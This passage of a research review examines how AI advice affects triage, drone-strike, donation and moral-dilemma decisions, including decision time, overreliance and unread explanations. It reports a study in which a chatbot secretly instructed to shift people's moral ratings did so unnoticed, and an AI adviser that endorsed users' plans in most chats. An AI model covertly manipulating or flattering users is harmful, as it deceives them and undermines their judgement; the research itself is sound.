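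These problems affect the comparison with manual decisions most. The difference in compliance between divided cases and full automation has the strongest statistical support of any. Practice alone can't easily explain it, because the person decided only some of the patients, but the machine may still have happened to get an unfavourable set of patients.

### Two measures that showed little

Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the four rounds, although the abstract by Van den Bosch and colleagues says that they "were able to exercise more control" with advice or divided cases. The researchers also showed participants four of their patients again and asked how satisfied they were with the decisions. Satisfaction averaged 3.1 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between rounds either.

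The claim about control seems to rest on guideline compliance, which the researchers treat as evidence of what they call normative control, the power to make the team follow rules from outside. By that definition, "more control" and "better compliance" are the same finding and should count only once in favour of cooperation. The questionnaire was not a good test of felt control either. None of its four statements mentions control, and one is about whether the participant's decisions led to a good distribution of care. A participant with no influence over the machine could agree with that statement if they thought the machine had shared out the beds well.

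The attempt to measure whether decisions fitted the participants' personal values failed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the averages were −0.02 for manual decisions, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 with divided cases and −0.14 under full automation. None of the differences was significant, and the overall average was not reliably different from zero. The researchers mostly blame the short questions about values.

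The figure for full automation suggests that the scoring was also flawed. In that round, the machine applied the participant's stated values by formula to every patient, so a measure of agreement with those values should have been clearly positive. This may be partly because the machine's rule gives symptoms much more weight than preferences, and partly because a favoured patient earned +1 only in intensive care, which had just three beds. Whatever the cause, the experiment can't show whether cooperation helps people to act on their own values.

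### What the health professionals said

The earlier experiment was too small for comparisons of this kind, but it gives a better idea of where people's effort went. Van der Waa and colleagues call their seven participants ambulance nurses in their introduction, but in describing their method they report that four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each spent about two hours alone with an interviewer and thought aloud while working. The rounds followed the same order for everyone, from manual decisions through advice and divided cases to full automation, but one participant missed the divided round because of a technical fault. The questionnaires served mainly to prompt questions in the interviews.

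On average, the professionals gave the simulation 76 out of 100 both for how well it matched triage as they understood it and for how realistic the pressures were. Two thought patients arrived too quickly.

Participants who received machine advice found the task difficult and strenuous. Knowing that a patient could get worse while they thought caused them stress, but they said that the survival chances on the screen helped them cope with the time pressure. They took advice that matched their first opinion as confirmation, and many changed their minds when it didn't match. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the recommendations actually came from ten laypeople. Following advice for this reason takes little effort and may not improve the decision.

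Dividing the cases felt faster than working with advice, and the professionals liked this. One of them deliberately left patients with the machine so that they would get care sooner. But most found it hard to keep an overview. The machine could fill an intensive-care bed while the professional was still considering someone else for it, so five of them felt that they had to watch the machine's patients as well as their own. The other two noticed that the machine was following their values, relied on it, and felt that they had more time for their own patients. (That makes seven people, one more than took part in the round, and the paper does not explain why.)

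The same machine saved work for the people who trusted it and created work for those who kept checking. This difference matters for the first premise because an average over both groups could be near zero even though nearly everyone found that the machine changed their workload. It would also be a mistake to count the saving as a benefit until someone has checked that the trust was deserved.

All the professionals were uncomfortable under full automation. Some blamed the pace, and others blamed being unable to overrule the machine. They were supposed to watch its decisions so they could improve its instructions for next time, but the four who had felt the pressure most had little motivation to do so. One said they did not feel part of a team because they had no role in the decisions.

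### Why the explanations went unread

In every round with a machine, the professionals could read explanations. These might show which facts about a patient had influenced the machine most, why it selected one kind of care over another, or how confident it was. Van der Waa and colleagues hoped the explanations would help people judge when to trust the machine. The professionals seldom used them, mainly because they felt short of time. "All that text took too much time to read", one said of the advice. Under full automation, another complained that reading a single explanation meant missing what happened to three other patients.

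Some of this pressure came from the professionals' own wish to decide quickly, and trust also contributed. One professional ignored the explanations because the machine was supposed to represent other doctors. This defeats the purpose of the explanations, since the people who most need to read them are those who trust the machine too much, and they are the least likely to see a reason to.

In interviews afterwards, the professionals nevertheless called the explanations useful, giving those that came with the advice an average of 3.4 out of 5. This rating is weak evidence, because they had mostly skipped the text. Several wanted pictures instead of text, and five missed having the survival statistics when they moved on from advice to divided cases. The professionals tended to ask for an explanation when the machine disagreed with them. A hospital could probably make explanations less of a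 burden by showing a number or a simple chart first, and more detail only where the doctor and the machine disagree.

### Responsibility when control works with a delay

The professionals could influence the machine in two ways. In the divided round they could take a patient back from it, which had an immediate effect. They had also answered the questions about their values beforehand, but the effect appeared only later, when the machine made its decisions. All of them valued being able to take patients back and said that it gave them some control. None felt that answering the questions gave them control, even though a few noticed that the machine was following their answers.

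Their sense of responsibility followed the same pattern. With machine advice, their agreement that they felt responsible for the patients' well-being averaged 4.6 out of 5. When cases were divided between them and the machine, the average was 4.2, and van der Waa and colleagues report that people felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the machine's. They felt least responsible under full automation. The first two averages differ by less than half a point among six or seven people, so the interviews are stronger evidence here than the ratings.

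Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less control and less responsibility when the consequences of their instructions come late. The delay may be the cause, but under full automation the professionals also could not intervene, which could explain the result just as well. Six of the seven liked that arrangement least because they could not directly influence the decisions. The seventh favoured it, on condition that the person could overrule the machine. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a round in which the machine decides every case from instructions given beforehand, but the person can still stop it.

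## Decision time and mental effort with machine advice

The triage experiments did not establish how long people take to decide with machine advice. Advice could slow doctors down by giving them more to read, or speed them up by sparing them some thinking.

### The steps of a decision

A decision with advice can have up to four steps: reading the case, forming a view, reading the advice and, if the advice differs from that view, resolving the disagreement. A manual decision has only the first two. A doctor who simply accepts the advice skips forming a view, and then has no disagreement to resolve. For the doctor with one free bed and two patients, the times in seconds might look like this (the numbers are invented):

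| Step | Manual decision | Accepting the advice | Weighing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading both records | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Forming a view | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Reading the advice | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Resolving disagreement (60 seconds in 30% of cases) | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Average total | 150 | 80 | 188 |

The same advice cuts the time almost in half for a doctor who accepts it without forming a view, and adds a quarter for one who forms a view. Most doctors would probably do some of each. With these numbers, advice saves time overall if the doctor accepts it without forming a view in more than about 35% of cases. At that rate, the average time is the same as for manual decisions, so a researcher who logged only total times would conclude that advice has no effect, even though the doctor would be spending longer on about two-thirds of the cases and barely thinking about the rest.

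Machine advice can save little time in easy cases. If a patient with mild symptoms arrives at a half-empty hospital, the doctor may form a view in five seconds, and spending another 20 on the advice loses time even if the doctor accepts it. People take longer to form a view when moral considerations conflict. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), which models people's answers to dilemmas about whether to swerve, reports that people answered faster when the trade-off was clear. Accepting the advice without first forming a view therefore saves the most time in hard cases, where the doctor's own judgement matters most.

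Researchers can time the steps of a decision separately. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), participants took longer to respond with an augmented-reality X-ray view than with a small map. After subtracting the time spent searching for options, the researchers found that participants without AI help took about equally long with either display. An experiment on moral advice could separate the steps by logging when a doctor opens the advice.

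### Logic puzzles with advice before or after a first answer

Some of the most useful timings come from a task with no moral content. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule prescribed tranquillisers for migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and the participant had to infer the low blood pressure from another symptom.

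Choosing the best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The machine recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would average 0.70.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on the puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had no advice. Others saw a recommendation and a short explanation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer after seeing the advice. Another group got a random mixture. Some participants in each group also saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien.

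| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No timers** | | | |
| No advice | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| **Timers** | | | |
| No advice | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Overreliance in the table is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that matched the participant's answer. It may include cases where the participant would have made the same mistake without advice.

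Without timers, people with advice were seven to ten seconds faster on average than people without it, but times in the no-advice group varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. Having to answer before seeing the advice added almost no time, perhaps because people who saw the advice straight away still worked through the puzzle to check it.

With timers, people who saw the advice with the puzzle took 41 seconds, about as long as people with no advice. Those who had to answer before seeing the advice took 55 seconds, 11 more than people with no advice, and that gap is about twice its standard error. So in these puzzles, advice added time only when people were in a hurry and also had to form their own view first. Both kinds of advice raised the score by more than 0.2.

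The benefit of answering first is less clear. It took people 14 seconds longer than seeing the advice straight away and reduced overreliance from 59% to 44%, but the scores were almost the same. This can happen because people who accept more bad recommendations tend to accept more good ones too.

The team's first experiment, with 159 people, gave different results. In shifts without timers, participants averaged 48 seconds when they saw the advice with the puzzle, 65 when they answered before seeing it, and 63 with no advice. But these participants alternated between shifts with and without timers, and once they had worked under time pressure, they stayed quick in the shifts without timers.

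People also differed in ways the averages don't show. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups by how much they over-relied on the machine. The group that over-relied less scored higher than both unaided people and the machine, which is complementarity, while the other group generally did not. This is partly because of how the groups were made, since people who reject bad recommendations are bound to score better. However, when the researchers grouped people by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes, the results for the last ten were much the same.

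An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra time helped the people who over-relied more. On hard puzzles with timers, answering first raised their score from 55% to 70%. The others scored about as well either way and were faster when the advice came with the puzzle. The paper also reports that people who over-relied more answered faster, as expected if they skip forming their own view. But the correlations it gives, −0.04 and −0.02, are far too weak to be significant with about 136 people, so they are probably errors or a different statistic.

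The puzzles are only a limited substitute for deciding who gets the last bed. The alien's rules determine the right answer, and the explanation included a fact that participants could check on the screen, but a doctor can't look up whether youth should outweigh fitness. Resolving a disagreement with the machine could therefore take much longer in a moral case, or the doctor might give up sooner.

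### Which answer survives when time runs out

Later studies of non-moral tasks give mixed evidence on whether people in a hurry rely more on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people assessed pathology images with AI advice. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 under time pressure, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people were more likely to switch to the machine's recommendation when they had more time.

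The order of answer and advice may explain the conflict. Cao's participants answered before seeing the advice, so if they had no time to resolve a disagreement, they were left with their own answer, whereas someone who sees the advice first and runs out of time is left with the machine's. The alien puzzles fit this explanation fairly well. Timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came with the puzzle, but by only 8 when people had answered first.

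Taking more time does not guarantee that people will spot bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on cases where the machine was wrong and still did worse on them. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated for longer but also tended to defer more to incorrect advice. A hospital that looked only at decision times would think that doctors who behaved this way were overseeing the machine well.

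### Strike decisions in 15 or 4 seconds

Times for single decisions are hard to find in experiments on moral advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people everyday dilemmas and replies from three AI advisers. Participants took a median of 21 minutes, but that includes a questionnaire about values, eight dilemmas and some further tasks, so it doesn't show how much time the advice added to any one decision.

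Instead of measuring how long people take, researchers can limit it. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, did this with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The participants played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. There were three kinds of scenario:

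- an attack was clearly justified, with enemies present and no risk to civilians or infrastructure
- an attack was clearly wrong, because there were no enemies or the harm to civilians and infrastructure would outweigh the military benefit
- the choice was morally difficult, because attacking risked serious harm to civilians or infrastructure and holding back could endanger allied troops

Each participant faced 60 scenarios of each kind. They had 15 seconds to decide in half of them and 4 seconds in the other half, and they worked both with and without AI support. The recommendation appeared after they had looked at the details, but they did not have to give an answer of their own first. If they ran out of time, the next scenario began.

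Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where attacking was justified, 2% of those where it was wrong and 60% of the morally difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of either the AI or the time limit on how often people attacked, although they had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions.

People may still have followed the advice. If the machine recommended attacking in some scenarios and holding back in others, a participant who always followed it could attack in the same overall percentage of scenarios as one who never did. To measure reliance, researchers have to compare each decision with the recommendation.

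The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* used a very similar task, also with military cadets and officers. Participants were more likely to make obviously wrong and morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, but time pressure did not strengthen this effect.

Hurrying did matter in an earlier experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, which Salatino and colleagues cite. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they noticed fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds rather than 25. The results may differ because an error in assigning vehicles takes time to find, while people can recognise an obviously wrong strike in four seconds.

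Advice may also make little difference when people can see the answer for themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre found that image-interpreting AI did not significantly influence people's choices in simple battlefield situations where they felt confident in their own senses.

The drone task could in principle measure moral quality. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers rated 128 situations and found 55 of them morally demanding. Five other officers said what they would do in those 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would attack. These experts chose to attack 20% of the time. If Salatino's participants saw the same scenarios, as the matching design suggests, they attacked about three times as often. This doesn't prove that either group was right, but a large gap between trainees and experienced officers would be worth explaining,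 as would whether advice or extra time narrows it.

Salatino and colleagues found clear effects on how responsible people felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, ratings averaged 75 without the AI and 69 with it. They also fell slightly when the time limit was shorter, from 73 to 71, with a somewhat larger drop in the morally difficult scenarios. The researchers take the effect of the shorter limit as support for the idea that time pressure increases mental load and may lead to overreliance, but they report no measure of mental load or overreliance. People with only four seconds may have felt less responsible simply because they had little time to think.

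### Effort when the machine gives reasons

A clock can't show how hard the decision felt. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, measured workload as well as answers. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas like the trolley problem and divided them into four groups:

- a control group answered without hearing anyone else
- a human group answered in a video call with six actors posing as participants
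- an AI group first heard an answer from what they believed was an AI
- an AI-reasoning group also heard a sentence or two of moral justification for the AI's answer

The AI was really a hidden assistant playing recordings of a robotic voice. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave an answer that went against the usual moral view.

People moved further towards these answers when the AI gave reasons. On the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity, the AI-reasoning group averaged 1.23 and the AI group 1.56, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The human group averaged 1.12, which was not clearly different from the AI-reasoning group's average. But in the human group, more than half of the answers people gave aloud differed from what they wrote down privately. Under 3% did in either AI group, so people who followed the AI seem to have believed the answers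 they gave.

The paper's account of the index is confusing, though. The index measures how far answers were from those "predicted" from the control group, yet the paper treats a small distance as conformity to the AI. Taken literally, a small distance would mean that the AI had not changed people's answers. The interviews support the researchers' reading, because people in the AI-reasoning group tended to describe the AI as a guide, while those in the AI group often dismissed it as badly trained.

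After the dilemmas, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index. The totals averaged 247 in the AI group, 276 in the human group and 279 in the AI-reasoning group, with no significant differences. If these are sums of all six scales, the averages per scale are about 41, 46 and 47 out of 100.

This result can't settle the first premise because the comparison leaves out the control group, so it can't show whether advice made the dilemmas harder than deciding alone. The three groups compared had 41, 41 and 42 members, which is 124 of the 165 participants. There was no sign that workload depended on who gave the advice or whether it came with reasons. The effect of adding reasons is still uncertain, with a rough 95% interval running from 2 points less work to 12 points more on the 100-point scale.

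People felt worse after the dilemmas than before, by similar amounts in all four groups, including the control group. This agrees with the triage simulation, where moral load was about the same with and without advice. Most of the unease probably came from the dilemmas themselves.

In the interviews, one participant in the AI group described hearing an answer opposite to their own, wondering if they had misunderstood, rereading the question and concluding that their own answer was the more moral one. The advice created extra work but did not change their answer. Someone in the AI-reasoning group said of the AI that "it would have been more difficult for me to choose without it". An average workload score could easily fail to show either experience.

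Reasons do not always make moral advice more persuasive. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people about pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five others. Advice moved their judgements about equally with or without an argument. One difference may be that Venerina's participants heard a series of strange answers and, without explanations, had good reason to think the machine was faulty.

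Krügel and colleagues suggest that people take advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. If that is right, advice should reduce the time and effort that moral decisions take, at least for people who accept it. Advice influences people even when it is unexplained, which is consistent with this idea but does not test it. A direct test would measure whether people who accept advice decide faster and with less effort than people who face the same dilemma alone.

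Venerina's experiment also did not test whether advice improved anyone's judgement, because the AI's answers were deliberately unusual. The paper describes those answers as deontological in one place but the resulting shift as utilitarian in another.

### Does extra time improve moral judgement?

The extra time a doctor takes because of machine advice might be worthwhile if slower moral decisions were better. Psychologists have tested the effect of time, mostly without machines, by hurrying some people through moral dilemmas and giving others longer.

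In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Cummins and Cummins, 2012), people took longest over the dilemmas on which they disagreed most. With no time limit, students took under three seconds to answer a transplant dilemma, and only 5% approved of the sacrifice. They took over seven seconds to decide whether to turn a runaway train towards their own terminally ill child to save five workers, and they split almost evenly.

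When Cummins and Cummins limited the time to about four and a half seconds, with two seconds' grace, people gave fewer utilitarian answers, both to the divisive dilemmas and to those where most people approve of the sacrifice. In a second experiment, 65 students answered each dilemma within six seconds and then again with no limit. Their answers became more utilitarian the second time, but only on the divisive dilemmas. This result was the same whether the question was about taking the action or refusing to take it, so people in a hurry were not just saying no.

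These students changed their minds without any advice or new information. In experiments where people answer, see a machine's recommendation and answer again, some would also have changed their answers without the recommendation. To separate these changes from the machine's influence, researchers need a comparison group that answers twice without advice.

A much larger study found no general effect of time. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait 35 seconds before they could answer. The table shows how many people in each group chose to sacrifice one person for the greater number:

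| Dilemma | Within 35 seconds | After 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a trolley to another track | 66% | 59% |
| Pushing a stranger off a footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Diverting deadly fumes in a hospital | 59% | 55% |
| Throwing an injured person out of a lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 49% | 45% |

The average difference could easily be due to chance. In the footbridge dilemma, however, people in a hurry were clearly more willing to push, the opposite of what Cummins and Cummins found. In the lifeboat dilemma, hurrying seems to have made people less willing to sacrifice someone. The researchers also tested mental effort, with 311 students. Some did a tiring attention task and, in part of the experiment, also had to remember a seven-digit number while answering. They gave slightly fewer utilitarian answers on average than the control group, 46% against 51%, but this difference was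 not significant either.

The time limits may explain some of the disagreement. In the 2012 experiments, the clock started after people had read the dilemma. The 35 seconds in the larger study seem to have included reading time. A slow reader would have spent much of that time reading, while a fast reader would have had plenty left to think. The limit may have shortened the reading step for some people and the step of forming a view for others.

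Everyday dilemmas can give a different result again. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, asked 150 people in China whether they would abandon an important task to help someone in danger. They chose to help in 34% of cases with unlimited time, 62% with a limit of three seconds and 69% with a limit of 1.9 seconds. In a second experiment, time pressure increased helping for friends, acquaintances and strangers alike. If helping was the right choice, the extra time made people's decisions worse. They may have used some of it to find excuses, but they may also have found good reasons to finish their task. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to give anything up to help.

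Taking more time changes some answers to moral dilemmas, but the direction of the change depends on the dilemma and the experiment. A more utilitarian answer is also not necessarily a better one, so these results don't show that moral decisions get better simply because they take longer.

What people think about may matter more than how long they take. In the largest experiment by Ng and colleagues, which had 503 participants, sensitivity to moral norms averaged 0.67 among those who thought of reasons, 0.61 among those who trusted their gut feeling and 0.59 among those who thought about that feeling. All three groups took 27 or 28 seconds per dilemma, including reading time.

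A hospital could therefore try asking doctors to think of a reason for their choice before they open the machine's advice. This might add less time than the figures for forming a view suggest, because a doctor who would have spent that time anyway only has to use it differently. Writing down a reason for every patient would take longer, though. In the experiments, people knew they would have to explain some of their answers but did so only at the end, and in the first two experiments they explained only five out of 48. It is also uncertain whether reading a machine's reasons would have the same effect, since a doctor who sees a justification on the screen may not look for another.

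## Whether people weigh machine advice or simply follow it

A doctor who looks for reasons for a decision before reading the machine's advice has something to judge the advice against. Whether judging the advice is worth the effort depends on how good it is and how well the doctor can tell good advice from bad.

### When advice helps

The table shows the four possible results when a doctor chooses between two options. "Right" means right by whatever standard the hospital uses, such as its guidelines.

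| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Helps if the doctor would otherwise have made a mistake | The doctor's mistake stands |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance, which does harm if the doctor would otherwise have been right | No harm, apart from the time spent on the advice |

Advice improves a decision only in the top left box, and only when the doctor was about to get it wrong.

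In the earlier example, the doctor alone is right in 70 cases out of 100 and the machine in 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6. They disagree in the other 38, where the machine is right in 24 and the doctor in 14. The next table shows how many decisions out of 100 end up right, depending on what the doctor does when they disagree. The last column repeats the calculation for a machine that is right only 60% of the time.

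| What the doctor does when the advice differs | Machine right 80% of the time | Machine right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 70 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 80 | 60 |
| Follows half of it at random | 75 | 65 |
| Follows 80% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong | 85 | 76 |

A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad always scores somewhere between what they and the machine would score alone, however long they spend reading. Doctors who can tell the difference fairly well achieve complementarity, meaning they score higher than either would alone, and they gain something even from a machine that is worse than they are.

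Nobody can supply these numbers for the last-bed case or for most of the dilemmas used in experiments on moral advice. Researchers can record whether people change their answers, but they usually have no standard for judging whether people should have changed them.

### How far advice moves people

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who worked with an adviser for three months in a command simulation. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Afterwards the cadets faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save every civilian (about six million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save every soldier (about four million deaths).

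The cadets first answered alone. They answered again after their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths. After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for the robot and the human adviser. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answer.

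These cadets appear to have followed whatever advice came last, but those who moved back after the second recommendation may have just been returning to their own view. That recommendation favoured sacrificing most of the soldiers and saving most of the civilians, as most cadets had leaned towards doing at the start. Every cadet received the advice in the same order. Reversing the order for half of them would have been a good test, because someone who weighs both considerations should end up in about the same place whichever comes first.

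The cadets' explanations changed along with their answers. In the robot group, the share who based their argument on the total number of deaths fell from 49% after the first advice to 22% after the second, while the share who argued for protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. At either stage, at most 8% of explanations amounted to "just following" the adviser, and Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice changed how cadets weighed the considerations. They may be right, but people can also adopt an answer first and find reasons for it afterwards. Some cadets resisted openly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another called the human adviser an idiot.

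*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation from the University of Regensburg, found that advice changed people's answers less. In the last of its four experiments, people answered two dilemmas about sacrificing someone and two everyday ones, then read advice from an AI or a person and answered again. When the advice opposed their first choice, they switched in 13% of cases with the AI and 17% with the human adviser. They followed roughly a quarter of the advice to be altruistic or to respect a rule against harm, but about 10% of the advice to be selfish or to sacrifice one person for several.

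Like Krügel and colleagues, Wolff argues that people use moral advice as a shortcut to save effort. In the first experiment, advice made difficult dilemmas feel easier. In the third, an AI and a person gave opposite advice, and participants showed no general preference for the person, which suggests that they cared little about who advised them. Wolff infers the effort-saving motive from these ratings and choices, because the experiments did not measure effort directly.

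This theory doesn't easily explain why people were selective. Selfish advice is as easy to follow as generous advice, so people who only wanted to save effort should have followed both about equally often. Perhaps they quickly check whether the advice sounds decent and, if it does, stop thinking. That check would catch a recommendation to cheat a friend, but it wouldn't help with the last bed, where both choices sound decent. The experiment with second answers is a weak test of the shortcut because participants had already worked out an answer before they saw the advice. Most kept their first answer, which was also the easiest thing to do.

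The averages seem to contradict the dissertation's further claim that people's ratings on a 100-point scale moved towards the advice even when their choices stayed the same. Higher numbers on this scale mean a more rule-based answer. Among people whose first choice the AI had opposed, ratings averaged 80 after utilitarian advice and 35 after rule-based advice. We would expect this if most people kept the view the AI had argued against.

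A conversation may have a more lasting effect than a single recommendation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. The participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. The participants discussed four other acts with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

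| Average rating of immorality | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot avoided moral topics (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way whenever people answer twice, so the shift could have happened without the chatbot. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started close to the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. They describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the change between the second and third ratings is too small to distinguish from chance.

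Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence. If so, that matters more than the size of the shift, because people can't weigh advice they don't recognise as advice.

### A donation with real money

A November 2026 experiment had a different result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT, others did so with another participant, and a third group decided alone.

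| | Average donation | Length of chat | Adviser's words per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | £25.80 | 4.1 minutes | 525 |
| Human advice | £28.30 | 5.2 minutes | 65 |
| No advice | £30.40 | – | – |

The differences in donations were not significant, even though participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI may still have made people somewhat less generous, since a rough 95% interval runs from £10 less to £1 more than the donations of people who had talked to nobody.

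This is one of the few experiments on moral advice that report how long the advice took. Four minutes of conversation produced no measurable change in behaviour. It may still have led to a better-considered decision, since the size of a donation is a poor measure of how well someone thought about it.

Real money could explain why these people did not change their decisions when the cadets did. The cadets were judging imaginary deaths and had no money at stake, whereas these people might actually have lost the money if they chose to give away another £20. In Wolff's experiment, which included a hypothetical donation, 14 of the 57 people who had first chosen selfishly switched after altruistic advice. But Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and others in which people's earnings were at stake, and advice to be dishonest still made them more dishonest, whether a person or an AI had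 written it.

The kind of advice probably matters more. The cadets' advisers and the Hong Kong chatbot argued for a fixed position. The AI in the donation experiment had no fixed position. It endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone. If the advice agrees with a participant's plan, they will donate the same amount whether they follow it or ignore it.

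The AI also seems to have adapted its recommendations to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the prize, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In the chats where it named a figure, it suggested £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Repeating the experiment with one chatbot that argues for large donations and another that argues for small ones would show whether directive advice still works when following it costs people money.

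### How good the advice is

People who can't tell good advice from bad depend on the adviser being good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from the column in Appiah's style. The 187 judges were academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students at Wharton, and members of the public. None of them knew who had written each answer.

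Judges who rated single answers found the two advisers about equally useful. Those who saw both answers side by side preferred the AI's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55% of the time, but there were too few of them to tell whether this was a real preference.

These judgements are about usefulness, and an answer can seem useful without being right. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it had found. Such advice would be hard to fault and often right, but mostly in cases where the reader already shared the common view. It could seldom correct a mistake that most people make.

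In a second experiment, with 642 people, those who knew which answer came from the AI found it the more useful one for 47% of dilemmas, compared with 54% among those who didn't know. The text was the same, so people were judging it partly by its source. Before seeing any advice, people wanted to hear from an AI rather than a human expert for only 27% of dilemmas. The rise from 27% to 47% is harder to interpret, because one group said whom they would like to ask and the other said which answer was more useful.

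In Wolff's last experiment, the perceived usefulness of the advice was the only thing found to predict whether someone would switch. If advice seems useful mainly when it agrees with what people expect, they will reject the advice that could correct their mistakes. Some evidence for this comes from *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment which reports that people cared more about whether a recommendation was intuitive than about whether it came from a nurse or an AI. A doctor about to make a mistake may therefore find the advice they need the least credible, because it goes against their expectations.

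### One kidney, two patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) studied a choice closer to the problem of the last bed. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, they had nine language models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies.

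When one transplant candidate was better on every factor, the models made the same choice as nearly everyone. They differed from people when the factors conflicted. Most people put age before drinking habits, while many of the models did the opposite. Two models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health, whereas people sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer. In the cases that divide people most, the models tended to give more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people tended to give more weight to how long each patient had been waiting.

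A model that disagrees with the majority may still be right, since most people might be mistaken about how much drinking should count, and the participants had no particular medical training. How an adviser handles close cases matters more. When the researchers repeated the choices with an option to flip a coin, people used it fairly regularly, but the models hardly ever did, even when the option read "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

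People may also flip a coin for poor reasons. In a Penn State news article about the study, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that they do so "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". Someone who flips a coin to avoid blame weighs the case no better than a machine that always picks a side. But a doctor reading a firm recommendation for the 30-year-old could not tell that the machine had nearly recommended the 70-year-old.

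Training models on people's choices helped only in part. Four smaller models trained on 3,960 human decisions became much better at predicting other human decisions. They also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

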